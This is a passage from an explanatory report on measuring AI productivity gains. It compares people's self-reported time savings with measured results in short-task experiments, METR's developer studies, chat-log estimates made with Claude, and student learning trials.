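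In the largest experiment, 600 people read the tasks and estimated how long each would take them alone and with help. Some imagined help from an AI, others from another participant whom the researchers described as highly intelligent. Another 1,001 people did the tasks, either alone or with the chatbot by random assignment, while a hidden timer ran.

| Average seconds per task | Alone | With AI | Saving |
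|---|---|---|---|
| What people expected | 97.1 | 41.4 | 55.7 |
| What the timer recorded | 93.7 | 86.2 | 7.5 |

People expected AI to cut the time they spent on the tasks by 57%. The actual saving was 8%, which could be due to chance. They predicted how long the tasks would take without AI to within a few seconds, but with AI the tasks took about twice as long as they expected. People who imagined getting help from another person instead of AI expected to save only 11 seconds.

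On the easy versions, people with AI took 70.2 seconds and people without it took 60.2. Because AI saved a little time on average, people with AI must have been faster on the harder versions, by roughly 25 seconds, or 20%.

AI did make the work feel easier. The average effort rating fell from 2.36 to 1.74 on a seven-point scale, a drop of 0.62, though people had expected a drop of 0.90.

### Prompting, waiting and reading

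The time a task takes with a chatbot consists of writing the prompt, waiting for the reply, and reading and using it. Yu and colleagues report 48.7 seconds for prompting and 37.6 for dealing with the reply. These add up to 86.3 seconds, nearly all of the average task time, and the paper gives no separate figure for waiting. The wait must be included in one of the two reported figures or be too short to matter.

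For a simple question, writing the prompt can take as long as answering it. About 41% of prompts were copied word for word from the task instructions. People who pasted in the instructions finished in 66 seconds on average, compared with 102 seconds for those who wrote their own prompts.

The AI group had to send at least one prompt per task, even to add 27 and 56. Some people already had an answer and used the chatbot to check it, including one who asked whether Simone Biles was an Olympic medallist. This probably makes AI look slower than it would be if people used it only where they wanted to. But the people making predictions were estimating the time with AI too, so the forced prompt doesn't explain why they were wrong by a factor of two.

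In another of the experiments, 498 people could choose whether to use the chatbot, and they still used it on 47% of tasks. People in the prediction group said they would rather use AI on 33% of tasks. More than a fifth of participants used the chatbot to work out which day comes two days after Monday.

### Judgments after using AI

In the remaining experiment, Yu and colleagues tested whether experience corrects these mistakes. Of 592 people, some did two tasks with AI, others did two tasks alone, and a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then got two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI.

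People who had just used AI chose it for 44.5% of the new tasks, while people who had worked alone chose it for 27.7%. The control group chose it about as often as the people who had worked alone, so using AI raised later use, and working alone didn't lower it. The people who had used AI also became worse at judging when it saves time. They were less likely to agree that the easy tasks were faster to do alone, although on average those tasks were.

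The shift was only about a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and participants still generally agreed that the easy tasks were faster without AI. Yu and colleagues asked them within the same session, so it's unclear whether the effect would last through a week of ordinary use. Some participants said they used AI out of inertia, including one who "was already using the chatbot". Inertia may explain the higher use without any change in their beliefs about speed.

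### From a one-minute task to a report

These results may not carry over to a report or an essay, mainly because the time spent prompting doesn't grow in step with the task. A 49-second prompt takes up more than half of a 94-second task but only about 3% of a 25-minute one. Even among these short tasks, AI saved the most time on two writing tasks, 89 seconds on the five-sentence review and 81 seconds on rewriting a rambling paragraph. It added 41 seconds when people had to name the colour that six others make when mixed. The 8% average therefore depends heavily on how many tiny questions the researchers included.

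Checking the reply, however, takes longer as the text grows. Yu and colleagues say they don't know how complex a task must be before AI really saves time.

People were overconfident on the harder versions too, underestimating their time with AI by 47 seconds, compared with 39 on the easy ones. But two-minute tasks can't show whether someone would misjudge a two-hour task by two minutes or by an hour. The participants were also predicting, while survey respondents look back on work they have done.

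### Programmers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study comparing reported with measured time on long, real tasks. METR ran it between February and June 2025, paying 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on 246 tasks that took two hours on average. The tasks came from large public software projects that the programmers had worked on for an average of five years.

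Each programmer listed tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether AI was allowed for that task. If it was, the programmer could use any AI tool or none, and most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet inside Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant. Another programmer usually reviewed the finished code, and the time spent on corrections counted toward the task's total.

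Before starting, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had saved them 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. Becker and colleagues also asked economists and machine-learning experts for forecasts, who predicted cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

The uncertainty around the 19% is wide, from 2% to 39% longer. The raw gap was 34%, but the programmers' own forecasts suggested that the coin flips had happened to allow AI on slightly harder tasks, and Becker and colleagues corrected for that.

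The measured times were also self-reported. The programmers wrote down how long each task took, usually while recording their screens. They could do this reasonably well, and even their forecasts gave a fair idea of which tasks would take long, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They misjudged how AI affected their times, which required them to imagine doing the same task without it.

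Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting and reviewing the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Some also said that working with AI took less effort. People who finish a job less tired may conclude that it went faster, which would fit the short-task experiments, where effort fell but times barely changed. Neither team tested this explanation directly.

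### What carries over from software to writing

Becker and colleagues studied only sixteen programmers and warn against generalising the slowdown. They found evidence that it came partly from the setting. The programmers knew their code very well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines, with unwritten conventions that the AI didn't know. A writer who knows ten years of one client's files well is in a similar position. These conditions don't apply to someone drafting a cover letter for an unfamiliar job, and they didn't apply to the professionals in Noy and Zhang's experiment, whose briefs contained everything they needed.

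The misjudgment may apply to more kinds of work than the slowdown does, because it is just as hard to imagine writing a memo without AI as fixing a bug without it. Little other evidence can test this. In May 2026 METR knew of no other study that had collected both survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure. The British business department's Copilot pilot came close, but it timed only 11 people on made-up tasks.

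The experiment shows that people can sincerely report a time saving of 20% while working more slowly. But its gap of 39 percentage points can't be used to correct other surveys, because it comes from 16 programmers using models from early 2025. American workers' answers imply a time saving of about 26% on the work they do with AI, and subtracting 39 points would turn that into a 13% slowdown for the whole country.

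### The repeat with newer tools

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. It eventually covered more than 800 tasks. By then many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can complete a multi-step task on their own after a single instruction. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reported the results.

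| Programmers | Change in time with AI | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| 10 who returned, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer ranges include the possibility of no effect. METR thinks programmers probably were faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but says the new data are only very weak evidence of how much faster, because the people and tasks that entered the experiment differed from those that stayed out. For the same reason, comparing the first two rows doesn't reliably show that AI went from slowing these people down to speeding them up in less than a year.

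### Missing people and missing tasks

Participants had to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI. More programmers than before refused to do this, even for money, so the experiment presumably lost those who expected AI to help them most.

Between 30% and 50% of the programmers who did join told METR that they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed".

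Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. Across all ten, AI cuts the work from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. If the programmer submits only the first six to the experiment, it will measure a saving of 10%, even if everyone records their time accurately.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Programmers paid by the hour don't lose money if they work more slowly without AI, but their own projects progress more slowly, and fewer people will accept that for a third of the pay. METR believes that people stayed out mainly because they expected more from AI, and that the pay cut contributed. Both changed at the same time, so the data can't separate their effects.

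Some programmers also didn't finish tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people tend to abandon the longest tasks, the average time without AI falls and AI looks less useful than it is.

All of this hides part of the gain only if AI really does save more time on the tasks that people won't do without it. Programmers in the 2025 experiment expected large savings and got none, which is a reason for doubt. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blogger's reanalysis of the published data (TFD, 2026), tasks took about 6% less time with AI overall. The saving was 12% on tasks where programmers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Their forecasts were right about where AI would save more, though 12% is a modest saving for such tasks.

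TFD also made a rough guess at the missing half by assuming that it resembled the tasks and the programmer with the largest savings, which gives an overall saving of about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that lean towards large savings and gave no ranges of uncertainty, so the 20% illustrates how much selection might matter.

Other problems in the repeat could bias the result in either direction. Some programmers said the quality of their finished work, such as how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, differed depending on whether they had AI. The timings understate AI's benefit if programmers wrote more with it, and overstate the benefit if the code was worse.

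### Several agents at once

Some programmers who used AI agents started one task and worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. They told METR that this made it hard to say how long each task had taken.

Suppose a programmer has two tasks that would each take an hour unaided. With AI agents, each task needs 10 minutes of instructions, then 40 minutes in which the agent works alone, then 10 minutes of checking. The programmer starts the second task as soon as the first agent is running, and finishes both after 70 minutes. Each task still took 60 minutes from start to finish, so a programmer who records those times reports no saving. Together, though, the tasks took 70 minutes instead of 120, a saving of 42%. Counting only the 20 minutes of attention each task needed gives a saving of 67%, which is the right figure if the programmer did something useful while both agents were running.

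METR considers overlapping work a less serious problem than the missing people and tasks. But in a separate analysis of seven of its own staff, METR pointed out that it could make any experiment that assigns tasks one at a time understate what AI can do. The person with the largest estimated time saving kept an average of 2.3 agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. With seven people this is only weak evidence, and some of the extra tasks may not have been worth much. The same problem arises in writing when someone answers email while a chatbot drafts a report.

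### Remedies

Self-reports can overstate a gain, and experiments that depend on reluctant volunteers can understate it. The true gain may lie between the two, but the range can be very wide. The newly recruited programmers in the repeat experiment took 4% less time with AI, while the median respondent in METR's survey of technical workers claimed to be three times as fast with it.

METR has proposed several ways to better measure how much time AI saves. One is to run shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, because it expects more people to agree to work without AI for a brief period. Another is to randomly assign each person to use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. Participants would then have much less reason to hold back particular tasks, but those who dislike working without AI would have more reason to refuse to take part, and an effect of the same size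 would be harder to detect. METR also plans to write more careful survey questions and combine them with studies of how people spend their time, to study records of AI use, and to test which tasks agents can complete alone.

A study could also give everyone the same task, so that participants can't hold back the tasks that suit AI best. Noy and Zhang did this with their writing briefs, but this left out what people know about their own jobs.

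METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reports a pilot of this design that also didn't require anyone to give up AI. Bravansky and Mahamud randomly gave participants one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same piece of software run faster, and waiting for an agent didn't count. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed ratio of 1.8 or a time saving of 45%. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it couldn't measure how much time either model saves compared with working alone.

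## Time savings estimated from chat records, and which tasks are counted

METR has proposed studying records of AI use as one remedy. This doesn't require volunteers willing to work without AI, and nobody has to remember how long a task took. But chat records show only work done with AI, so researchers still have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it. In the largest study of this kind, they had the chatbot make those estimates.

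Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, used the chatbot Claude to analyse 100,000 conversations. By Claude's estimates, AI cut the time people needed for a task by about 80% on average, a speed ratio of 5. That is twice the time saving that Noy and Zhang measured in 2023. Tamkin and McCrory wrote the study for Anthropic, which sells Claude and benefits if people believe it saves a lot of time.

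### Two estimates for each conversation

The conversations came from the free and paid versions of Claude.ai in autumn 2025. For each one, Claude estimated how many hours a competent professional with the right skills, background information and tools would need to do what the chatbot had done. Claude also estimated how many minutes the user had spent, based on factors such as the number of messages and how fast people type and read.

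Some estimates were extreme, putting certain programming tasks at years of work for a person. To limit their influence, Tamkin and McCrory matched the conversations to O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation, and used the median estimate for each task. The average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, so a saving of 80% leaves about 17 minutes.

Claude estimated that AI saved 87% of the time needed to prepare invoices, memos and similar documents, but only 20% of the time needed to check diagnostic images. For developing a school curriculum, it estimated 4.5 hours without AI and 11 minutes with it, a saving of 96%.

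### How well Claude estimates time

Tamkin and McCrory reworded the question to see whether Claude's estimates changed, for example by asking about a "skilled professional" instead of an "employee with appropriate skills". The estimates correlated at 0.89 to 0.93 across wordings, so they are consistent, but they could still be wrong.

Tamkin and McCrory also tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had logged the actual time. Claude saw only each task's title and description. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the logged times, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own forecasts. Both figures use logarithms of the times, so that a few very long tasks don't dominate. Claude's estimates therefore explain about 21% of the variation in task length (the square of the correlation), and the developers' explain 45%. Tamkin and McCrory call Claude only slightly worse than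 the developers. That is fair for ranking tasks from short to long, where the correlations were 0.44 and 0.50, but generous given the larger gap in the first pair of correlations.

Correlations also can't show whether all the estimates are too high. If every estimate were double the true time, the correlation would be the same, but the average task would take 42 minutes without AI instead of 84. With 17 minutes of assisted work, the saving would then be 60% rather than 80%. In the test, Claude tended to overestimate, especially on short tasks, though it underestimated long ones. The test included no writing tasks and covered only the time without AI. Tamkin and McCrory had no measured times to compare with Claude's estimates of how long users spent in the chat.

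METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tried a similar method on 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its staff. GPT-5 estimated how long the work would have taken without AI. METR measured the time with AI by counting every ten-minute window in which the person had typed a message, which is better than having a model guess. The resulting speedups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x.

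For most of the 34 sessions that staff also estimated, the judge gave a longer time without AI than they did. METR also asked several staff members at the end of some working days how much faster Claude Code had made them, and all their answers were below the judge's figures. Programmers in METR's 2025 experiment overestimated how much time AI saved them, so estimates even higher than the staff's own are a bad sign for the method. METR treats the judge's figures as a rough upper limit.

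### What happens after the chat

Suppose a letter to a client would take an hour to write unaided, and someone gets a draft from Claude in eight minutes. The saving depends on what they do next:

| After the chat, the writer | Total minutes | Time saving |
|---|---|---|
| sends the draft as it is | 8 | 87% |
| spends 25 minutes checking and editing it | 33 | 45% |
| discards it and writes the letter unaided | 68 | −13% |

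Chat records may not show what people do after a conversation ends. Tamkin and McCrory say they cannot account for the time people spend checking and refining Claude's work elsewhere, or for people who continue the task in a new chat. They told Claude to allow for directly relevant work outside the conversation, but Claude had to guess how much there was. METR told its judge to count rejected work as zero, but the judge tended to assume success when someone left without complaining.

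Comparing users with a competent professional can also overstate the time they save. METR points out that people usually specialise in the tasks they do, so many would be faster than the imagined professional, and their real saving would be smaller. An average over all conversations also counts an essay that a student handed over to Claude as a large saving, though it may not be a gain at all. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) classified a million conversations from November 2025 using Claude, which labelled 46% as work, 35% as personal and 19% as coursework.

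### From conversations to 1.8% a year

To estimate what the savings could mean for the American economy, Tamkin and McCrory had Claude estimate what share of the week workers in each occupation spend on each O\*NET task. They took the natural logarithm of each task's speed ratio (1.61 for a ratio of 5) and counted tasks that didn't appear in the conversations as zero. They then weighted each result by the time workers spend on the task and by the occupation's share of all US wages, and added up the weighted results.

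METR has reconstructed the calculation in a simpler form. People regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and multiplying 0.11 by 1.61 gives a productivity gain of about 0.18. Tamkin and McCrory assume that everyone adopts AI over ten years, so the gain adds about 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth during that time. This would double the growth rate, which has averaged 1.8% since 2019. They describe this as an exercise, not a prediction, partly because it assumes that AI models stop improving.

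The logarithm comes from Hulten's theorem, a standard result for adding up small improvements across an economy. For changes as large as an 80% cut in time, the formula holds only if people keep spending the same share of their time on the tasks that got faster. Cunningham gives the example of a task that takes 10% of someone's time and becomes five times as fast. Total output rises by 17.5% if the share of time stays the same, by only 8.7% if the person has to do all their tasks in fixed proportions, and by 40% if they can readily switch to the faster task.

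Appel and colleagues revised the estimate in January 2026. They scaled down each task's gain by the share of its conversations that Claude rated as successful, which averaged 67% on Claude.ai. They also tried different assumptions about how easily workers can switch between tasks, and repeated the analysis for companies that build Claude into their own software.

| Percentage points added to yearly productivity growth | Claude.ai | Companies' software |
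|---|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Adjusted for unsuccessful tasks | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Slower tasks hold back the rest of the job | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Both adjustments | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Workers switch easily to faster tasks | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing estimates well below its headline figure, but a footnote shows that the headline also depends on a cut-off for rare tasks. Appel and colleagues counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in their million conversations. They chose that threshold because it reproduces the earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year, so the match between the two studies doesn't confirm the first one. Counting every task with at least 15 conversations gives roughly 5 points a year.

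Estimates of the time saved also differ between studies. Appel and colleagues report averages of 3.1 hours without AI and 15.4 minutes with it, which implies a saving of 92%. The time without AI is more than twice the 1.4 hours in the first study, probably in large part because that study used medians to limit the effect of extreme estimates.

Chat records have also become less informative as people hand AI longer jobs. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) says, "Chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people are using AI". The median chat that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. A single prompt gives little evidence of how long the person spent on the post.

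### Old tasks, new tasks and value

Even if Claude estimated every conversation perfectly, the average could mislead, because people do more of whatever AI makes quick. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports that the largest gains users described came most often from taking on new tasks. A time saving therefore depends on the task mix, meaning the set of tasks, and the amount of each, over which someone calculates it. METR distinguishes three measures:

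| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Old tasks | Time without AI divided by time with AI, for the tasks people did before they had AI |
| New tasks | The same ratio, for the tasks people choose once they have AI |
| Value | What people's output is worth with AI, divided by what it was worth before |

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) defines three measures of the gain from AI. Each task takes *a* hours without AI and *b* hours with it, and a person does it *x* times a day before getting AI and *y* times a day afterwards. The gain on old tasks is Σ*ax*/Σ*bx* and the gain on new tasks is Σ*ay*/Σ*by*, where Σ means the sum over all tasks. If *u* is the value of a day's work, the gain in value is *u*(*y*)/*u*(*x*).

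METR illustrates the measures with a software engineer, but the same example works for an office worker who spends eight hours a day writing long emails and reports. An email or a report takes an hour, and the worker writes four of each. AI then halves the time for a report but doesn't help with emails. The worker still spends four hours on emails and four on reports, and now produces four emails and eight reports.

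The old tasks, four emails and four reports, took eight hours without AI and would take six with it, a gain of 33% (8/6). The new tasks, four emails and eight reports, take eight hours with AI and would take 12 without it, a gain of 50% (12/8).

The gain in value depends on how much the emails and reports are worth together. Suppose the value of a day is the square root of emails times reports, so that extra reports are worth less and less if the number of emails doesn't grow. Value then rises from √(4 × 4), which is 4, to √(4 × 8), or about 5.66, a gain of 41%. Splitting the day equally also gives the highest value under this formula. Three hours of emails and five of reports would give √(3 × 10), or about 5.48.

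### Why the gain in value falls between the other two

With AI, the worker could keep the old mix and finish 5⅓ emails and 5⅓ reports in eight hours, which is worth 33% more than before. The worker would choose a different mix only if it were worth at least as much, so value rises by at least 33%.

The gain can't be above 50%. Without AI, the worker could write the same four emails and eight reports in 12 hours, but would do better to write six of each, which is worth 6, or 50% more than the original day. The eight-hour day with AI therefore can't be worth more than 12 hours without it. The worker would need about 11.3 hours without AI to produce the same value.

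The range gets much wider when AI saves more time. If a report that used to take five hours takes one with AI, an 80% saving, one worker's gain from the tool is 67% measured on old tasks, 124% measured by value and 200% measured on new tasks.

This reasoning assumes that people know how much time AI saves them on each task, that they are free to choose their tasks, and that doubling everything they produce doubles its value. Real workplaces often break the first two assumptions. Suppose that reports take 20% longer with AI, but a manager who thinks they are quicker tells the worker to spend six hours on them. The worker now produces two emails and five reports. Measured on the old tasks, this is a loss of 9%, and on the new tasks, 12.5%. The value of the day falls from 4 to √(2 × 5), a loss of 21%. METR also notes that people may use AI on tasks where it doesn't yet help in the hope of getting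 better at it, and that there is no standard way to divide work into tasks.

### Why the 80% may not apply to the whole task

METR thinks Tamkin and McCrory's growth estimate probably overstates the gain in value, because it uses O\*NET's list of tasks. Each O\*NET task covers many different pieces of work, and people bring Claude the ones it speeds up most. The list also describes work much as it was before AI, which by itself would seem to make the estimate too low.

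One O\*NET task, for example, covers preparing invoices, reports, memos, letters and other documents. Suppose someone spends ten hours a week on this task. Two hours go on memos that summarise existing material, which AI makes five times as fast to write, and eight go on memos that depend on talking to colleagues, where AI doesn't help. The same work would now take 8.4 hours, a saving of 16%. But this person uses Claude only for the summaries, so the chat records show a saving of 80%, and Tamkin and McCrory's method applies that figure to all ten hours.

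The person may also write more summaries because they are quick. If they still spend two hours a week on them, they now produce five times as many, and their total time on documents doesn't change. The chat records wouldn't show whether anyone needed the extra summaries. METR concludes that a very large speed-up on the observed tasks can come with a very small gain in value.

### Ten drafts where one was wanted

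METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task", after the luxury car. Cunningham compares it to a Cadillac that now costs the same as a Toyota, while the prices of other cars haven't changed. Buyers are better off, but by less than the full price of a Cadillac, since they weren't willing to pay that before.

Suppose a press release takes an hour to write unaided. With a chatbot, the writer spends five minutes on the prompt and two minutes reading each draft. A single draft therefore takes seven minutes, a time saving of 88%. If the writer asks for ten drafts and reads them all before picking one, the job takes 25 minutes. The writer needed only one press release, so the saving is 58%. An estimate that counts all ten drafts, which would have taken ten hours to write by hand, would put the saving at 96%.

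Reading the nine extra drafts takes 18 minutes, which is worthwhile only if the best of the ten is enough better than the first. This may be true for an important announcement, but Jo and Raghavan found that drafts from the same model tend to resemble one another, so they may differ little in quality. Reading can also become the most time-consuming part of the work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their AI agents produce.

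Tasks that people would have skipped without AI seem to be common. Anthropic's staff said in an internal survey that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened without it, according to METR. METR also examined eight pieces of finished code by one of its own staff, who would have skipped about three and a half of them without AI. Those accounted for 47% of the time that all eight were estimated to take without AI. Epoch AI, a research group, has also used AI judges to estimate how long engineers' work would have taken without AI. It calls its results an upper bound because the engineers might have skipped some of that work. Such tasks also help explain why METR's survey respondents claimed larger gains in speed than in value.

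Cunningham compares this to a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Someone who used to buy no gold now spends 1% of their income on it. At the old price, that gold would have cost their entire income, so the machine seems to have almost doubled what they can afford. But without the machine, they would have bought no gold and used steel or bronze instead.

To measure how much of this work people value, Cunningham suggests asking them which tasks they would do with and without AI, or adding a small obstacle, such as a minute of puzzles before each use of the chatbot, and recording which tasks they give up. A writer who asks for one draft instead of ten to avoid a one-minute delay probably didn't value the other nine much.

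## Students tested after the chatbot is taken away

To find out how much students learn when a chatbot helps with their work, researchers randomly choose which students may use AI for a task. Then they take the AI away and give everyone the same test.

Researchers measure students' assisted performance while they work with the chatbot and their unassisted performance on a test after it is taken away. Some also repeat the test days or weeks later. If the students who had AI score lower than the others on the first test, they learned less. If they fall behind only on the later test, they learned as much but forgot faster.

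Experiments that test students after taking the chatbot away have produced mixed results. Students with AI learned more in Contractor and Reyes's experiment but remembered less in two smaller ones. In another, they wrote better essays but did not clearly learn more or less than other students.

### Thirty-five minutes on an unfamiliar topic

Contractor and Reyes ran their experiment at Middlebury College in the United States in spring 2025. They randomly assigned each of the 211 undergraduates one of three topics: blockchain (the record-keeping technology behind Bitcoin), carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. Most knew little about their topic, and on a short multiple-choice test beforehand they answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

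The students then had up to 35 minutes to learn about the topic and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone got an introductory text that takes about five minutes to read and could search the web. Half the students also had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, open in a browser tab, and staff told them to feel free to use it. The other half had to work without generative AI, while two supervisors in each room watched for rule-breaking.

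Immediately afterwards, everyone took a five-question test without notes, internet or AI. About a week later, 205 of them came back, took a ten-question test and had 20 minutes to write an essay answering a different question on the same topic. Nobody had told them to expect more tests, and only 5% had looked anything up in between. Correct answers and good essays earned them tickets in a cash lottery, so they had a reason to learn the material as well as write well.

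| Outcome | Average without AI | Gain with AI allowed | Gain in SDs | Chance of a gap this large if AI made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test straight after studying | 56.3% | 7.2 points | 0.28 | 2% |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | 3.9 points | 0.21 | 7% |
| Essay written during the session | 5.5 out of 10 | 0.45 points | 0.34 | 2% |
| Essay written a week later, without AI | 4.5 out of 10 | 0.33 points | 0.24 | 8% |

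These gains are the estimated effect of having access to ChatGPT. For students who used it because they were allowed to, Contractor and Reyes estimate a gain of about 10 points (0.41 SD) on the first test.

The higher marks on the first essay reflect both what students learned and text that ChatGPT wrote. AI-detection software flagged about 7% of the text in the control group's essays and 22 percentage points more in the ChatGPT group's. It flagged almost nothing in either group's second essays, written a week later, so the 0.24 SD gain on those essays comes from what the students could do themselves. Their use of evidence and examples improved most, by 0.35 SD, as one would expect if they remembered more about the topic.

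Students with AI did not feel that they had learned more, as both groups rated their own knowledge at a little under 5 out of 10 after the session. A week later, students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their test score by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured effect. Students who had been allowed to use it guessed 3 points, close to the measured effect. Some of the control group may have guessed high because they imagined having ChatGPT during the test. Still, access to AI seems to have made these students' expectations more realistic, whereas in Yu and colleagues' short-task experiments, using AI made people worse at judging when it saves time.

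### Cheating, grading and weaker results after a week

Some of the gain on the first test probably came from cheating. About 1% of students without AI later admitted to using forbidden help on that test, compared with roughly 11% of those with AI. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for about a fifth of the gain. Excluding the students who admitted it lowers the effect from 0.28 SD to 0.15 SD, but also makes the groups less comparable.

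Nobody appears to have cheated a week later, so those results are cleaner, but they are also statistically weaker. Neither the test gain nor the essay gain is significant at the usual 5% level. Gains on both are slightly stronger evidence than a gain on one, but they come from the same 205 people, so they aren't independent confirmations.

The results also changed between drafts. In July 2026, Contractor and Reyes reported that students wrote only slightly better essays with AI and that the estimate was imprecise. In the October draft, the difference was 0.34 SD and unlikely to be due to chance, while the gain on the delayed test fell from 5.1 points to 3.9. Since the experiment was the same, the changes must come from the grading or the analysis. The October essay marks average ratings from three or four people with postgraduate degrees and from an AI model, Claude Fable 5.1. An AI judge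 may favour AI-written text, which could inflate the gain on the first essay but shouldn't matter much for the second, which students wrote themselves.

### Study time and learning per minute

A chatbot can affect how much students learn by changing how long they study, because someone who finishes an essay in half the time may stop there. It can also change how much they learn per minute, for example by explaining a difficult idea on request.

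Contractor and Reyes designed their experiment to measure learning per minute. Students could stop studying before the 35 minutes were up but had little reason to, because they couldn't finish the session until 50 minutes after it began. Both groups studied for about 33 minutes, so a difference in test scores has to come from how they used that time.

The experiment's results can also be used to estimate how much study time a student could save with AI without learning less. If AI multiplies learning per minute by *g* and the student saves a share *s* of the study time, total learning is *g*(1 − *s*) times what it would be without AI. In the experiment, students without AI went from about 31% correct to 56%, a rise of roughly 26 points. Those with AI gained about 7 points more, so *g* is roughly 33/26, or 1.28. A student with AI therefore learns as much as one without it when *s* is 1 − 1/*g*,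 or 22%, which means studying for about 27 minutes instead of 35. If the student saved 40% of the time, as Noy and Zhang's professionals did, total learning would fall by 23%.

This calculation assumes that every minute teaches the same amount. The first minutes probably teach more than the last, so students may be able to cut their time by somewhat more than 22% before they learn less than they would without the chatbot. Still, the calculation shows how the same chatbot could help students in a laboratory and harm them at home. Contractor and Reyes warn against concluding that widespread AI use would raise learning overall, because students normally choose how long to work and many probably use AI to save time.

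Without AI, students spent 53% of the session on writing activities, such as drafting and note-taking, and 44% on reading and searching. With AI, about 5 percentage points moved away from writing, mostly to reading and searching. In a session of this length, that is less than two minutes, which seems too little to produce a quarter more learning by itself. Students with AI also rated the session as more enjoyable, by 0.6 points out of 10. Better explanations may matter more than either change, but the experiment didn't vary the three separately.

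Contractor and Reyes model a student who divides effort between research and writing. Both build knowledge, which also improves the essay. When the student uses AI as a tutor, each minute of reading teaches more, so reading becomes more worthwhile. When AI writes the essay instead, the student's knowledge no longer improves it, so the student has less reason to read or write and learns less. In the model, students delegate when the AI's essay is good enough compared with the one they would write, and those who care more about knowing the subject are slower to do so.

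### Asking for an explanation or for an essay

According to the model, students who use AI as a tutor should keep their advantage when it is gone, and students who have it write for them should lose theirs. To check this, a research assistant read the ChatGPT conversations and sorted the students by how they had used it. Each figure in the table is the difference from the control group in SDs:

| What ChatGPT did | Students | First test | Test a week later | First essay | Essay a week later |
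|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained or gave feedback | 46 | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
| Both explained and wrote | 20 | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Did the work | 7 | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

The results fit the model well. The seven students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in by far the best essays, but a week later their essays were slightly worse than the control group's. Students who asked it only for explanations wrote ordinary essays at first but did somewhat better than the control group on everything afterwards.

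But there were only seven of these students, and the uncertainty range around their delayed test result runs from about 1 SD below the control group to 0.5 SD above it. The sorting is also unstable. When Contractor and Reyes had an AI model classify the same conversations, it put 18 students in the group that had ChatGPT do the work and only 38 in the group that asked for explanations. In their July version, 32% of AI users counted as having AI do the work, compared with 9% in October, partly because the October version has a separate category for students who did both.

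The main problem is that the students chose how to use ChatGPT, which a bigger sample wouldn't fix. Someone with no interest in carbon capture may ask for a finished essay, and would also have learned little about it without AI. The groups already differed before the session. The seven students who had ChatGPT do the work had answered 43% of the first questions correctly, compared with 27% for those who asked for explanations. Five of the seven were men, compared with about a quarter of the other group. Access to AI was randomly assigned, so the overall gain is an effect of access. Only trials that randomly assign students to different kinds of help can establish whether the kind of help makes the difference.

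### A surprise test after 45 days

Barcaui, in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, reports a loss. In November 2024, 120 business undergraduates at a Brazilian university had two weeks to study topics in artificial intelligence and prepare a ten-minute presentation for a small group of classmates. Half could use ChatGPT freely, through a web page labeled GPT-4. The others could use only course notes, textbooks, library databases and ordinary web searches.

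About 45 days later, Barcaui invited the students to a follow-up session without saying what it was for, and gave them 20 multiple-choice questions. The 85 who came were split almost evenly between the groups. Those who had used ChatGPT averaged 57.5%, and the others averaged 68.5%. The 11-point gap is 0.68 SD, more than three times the delayed gain at Middlebury.

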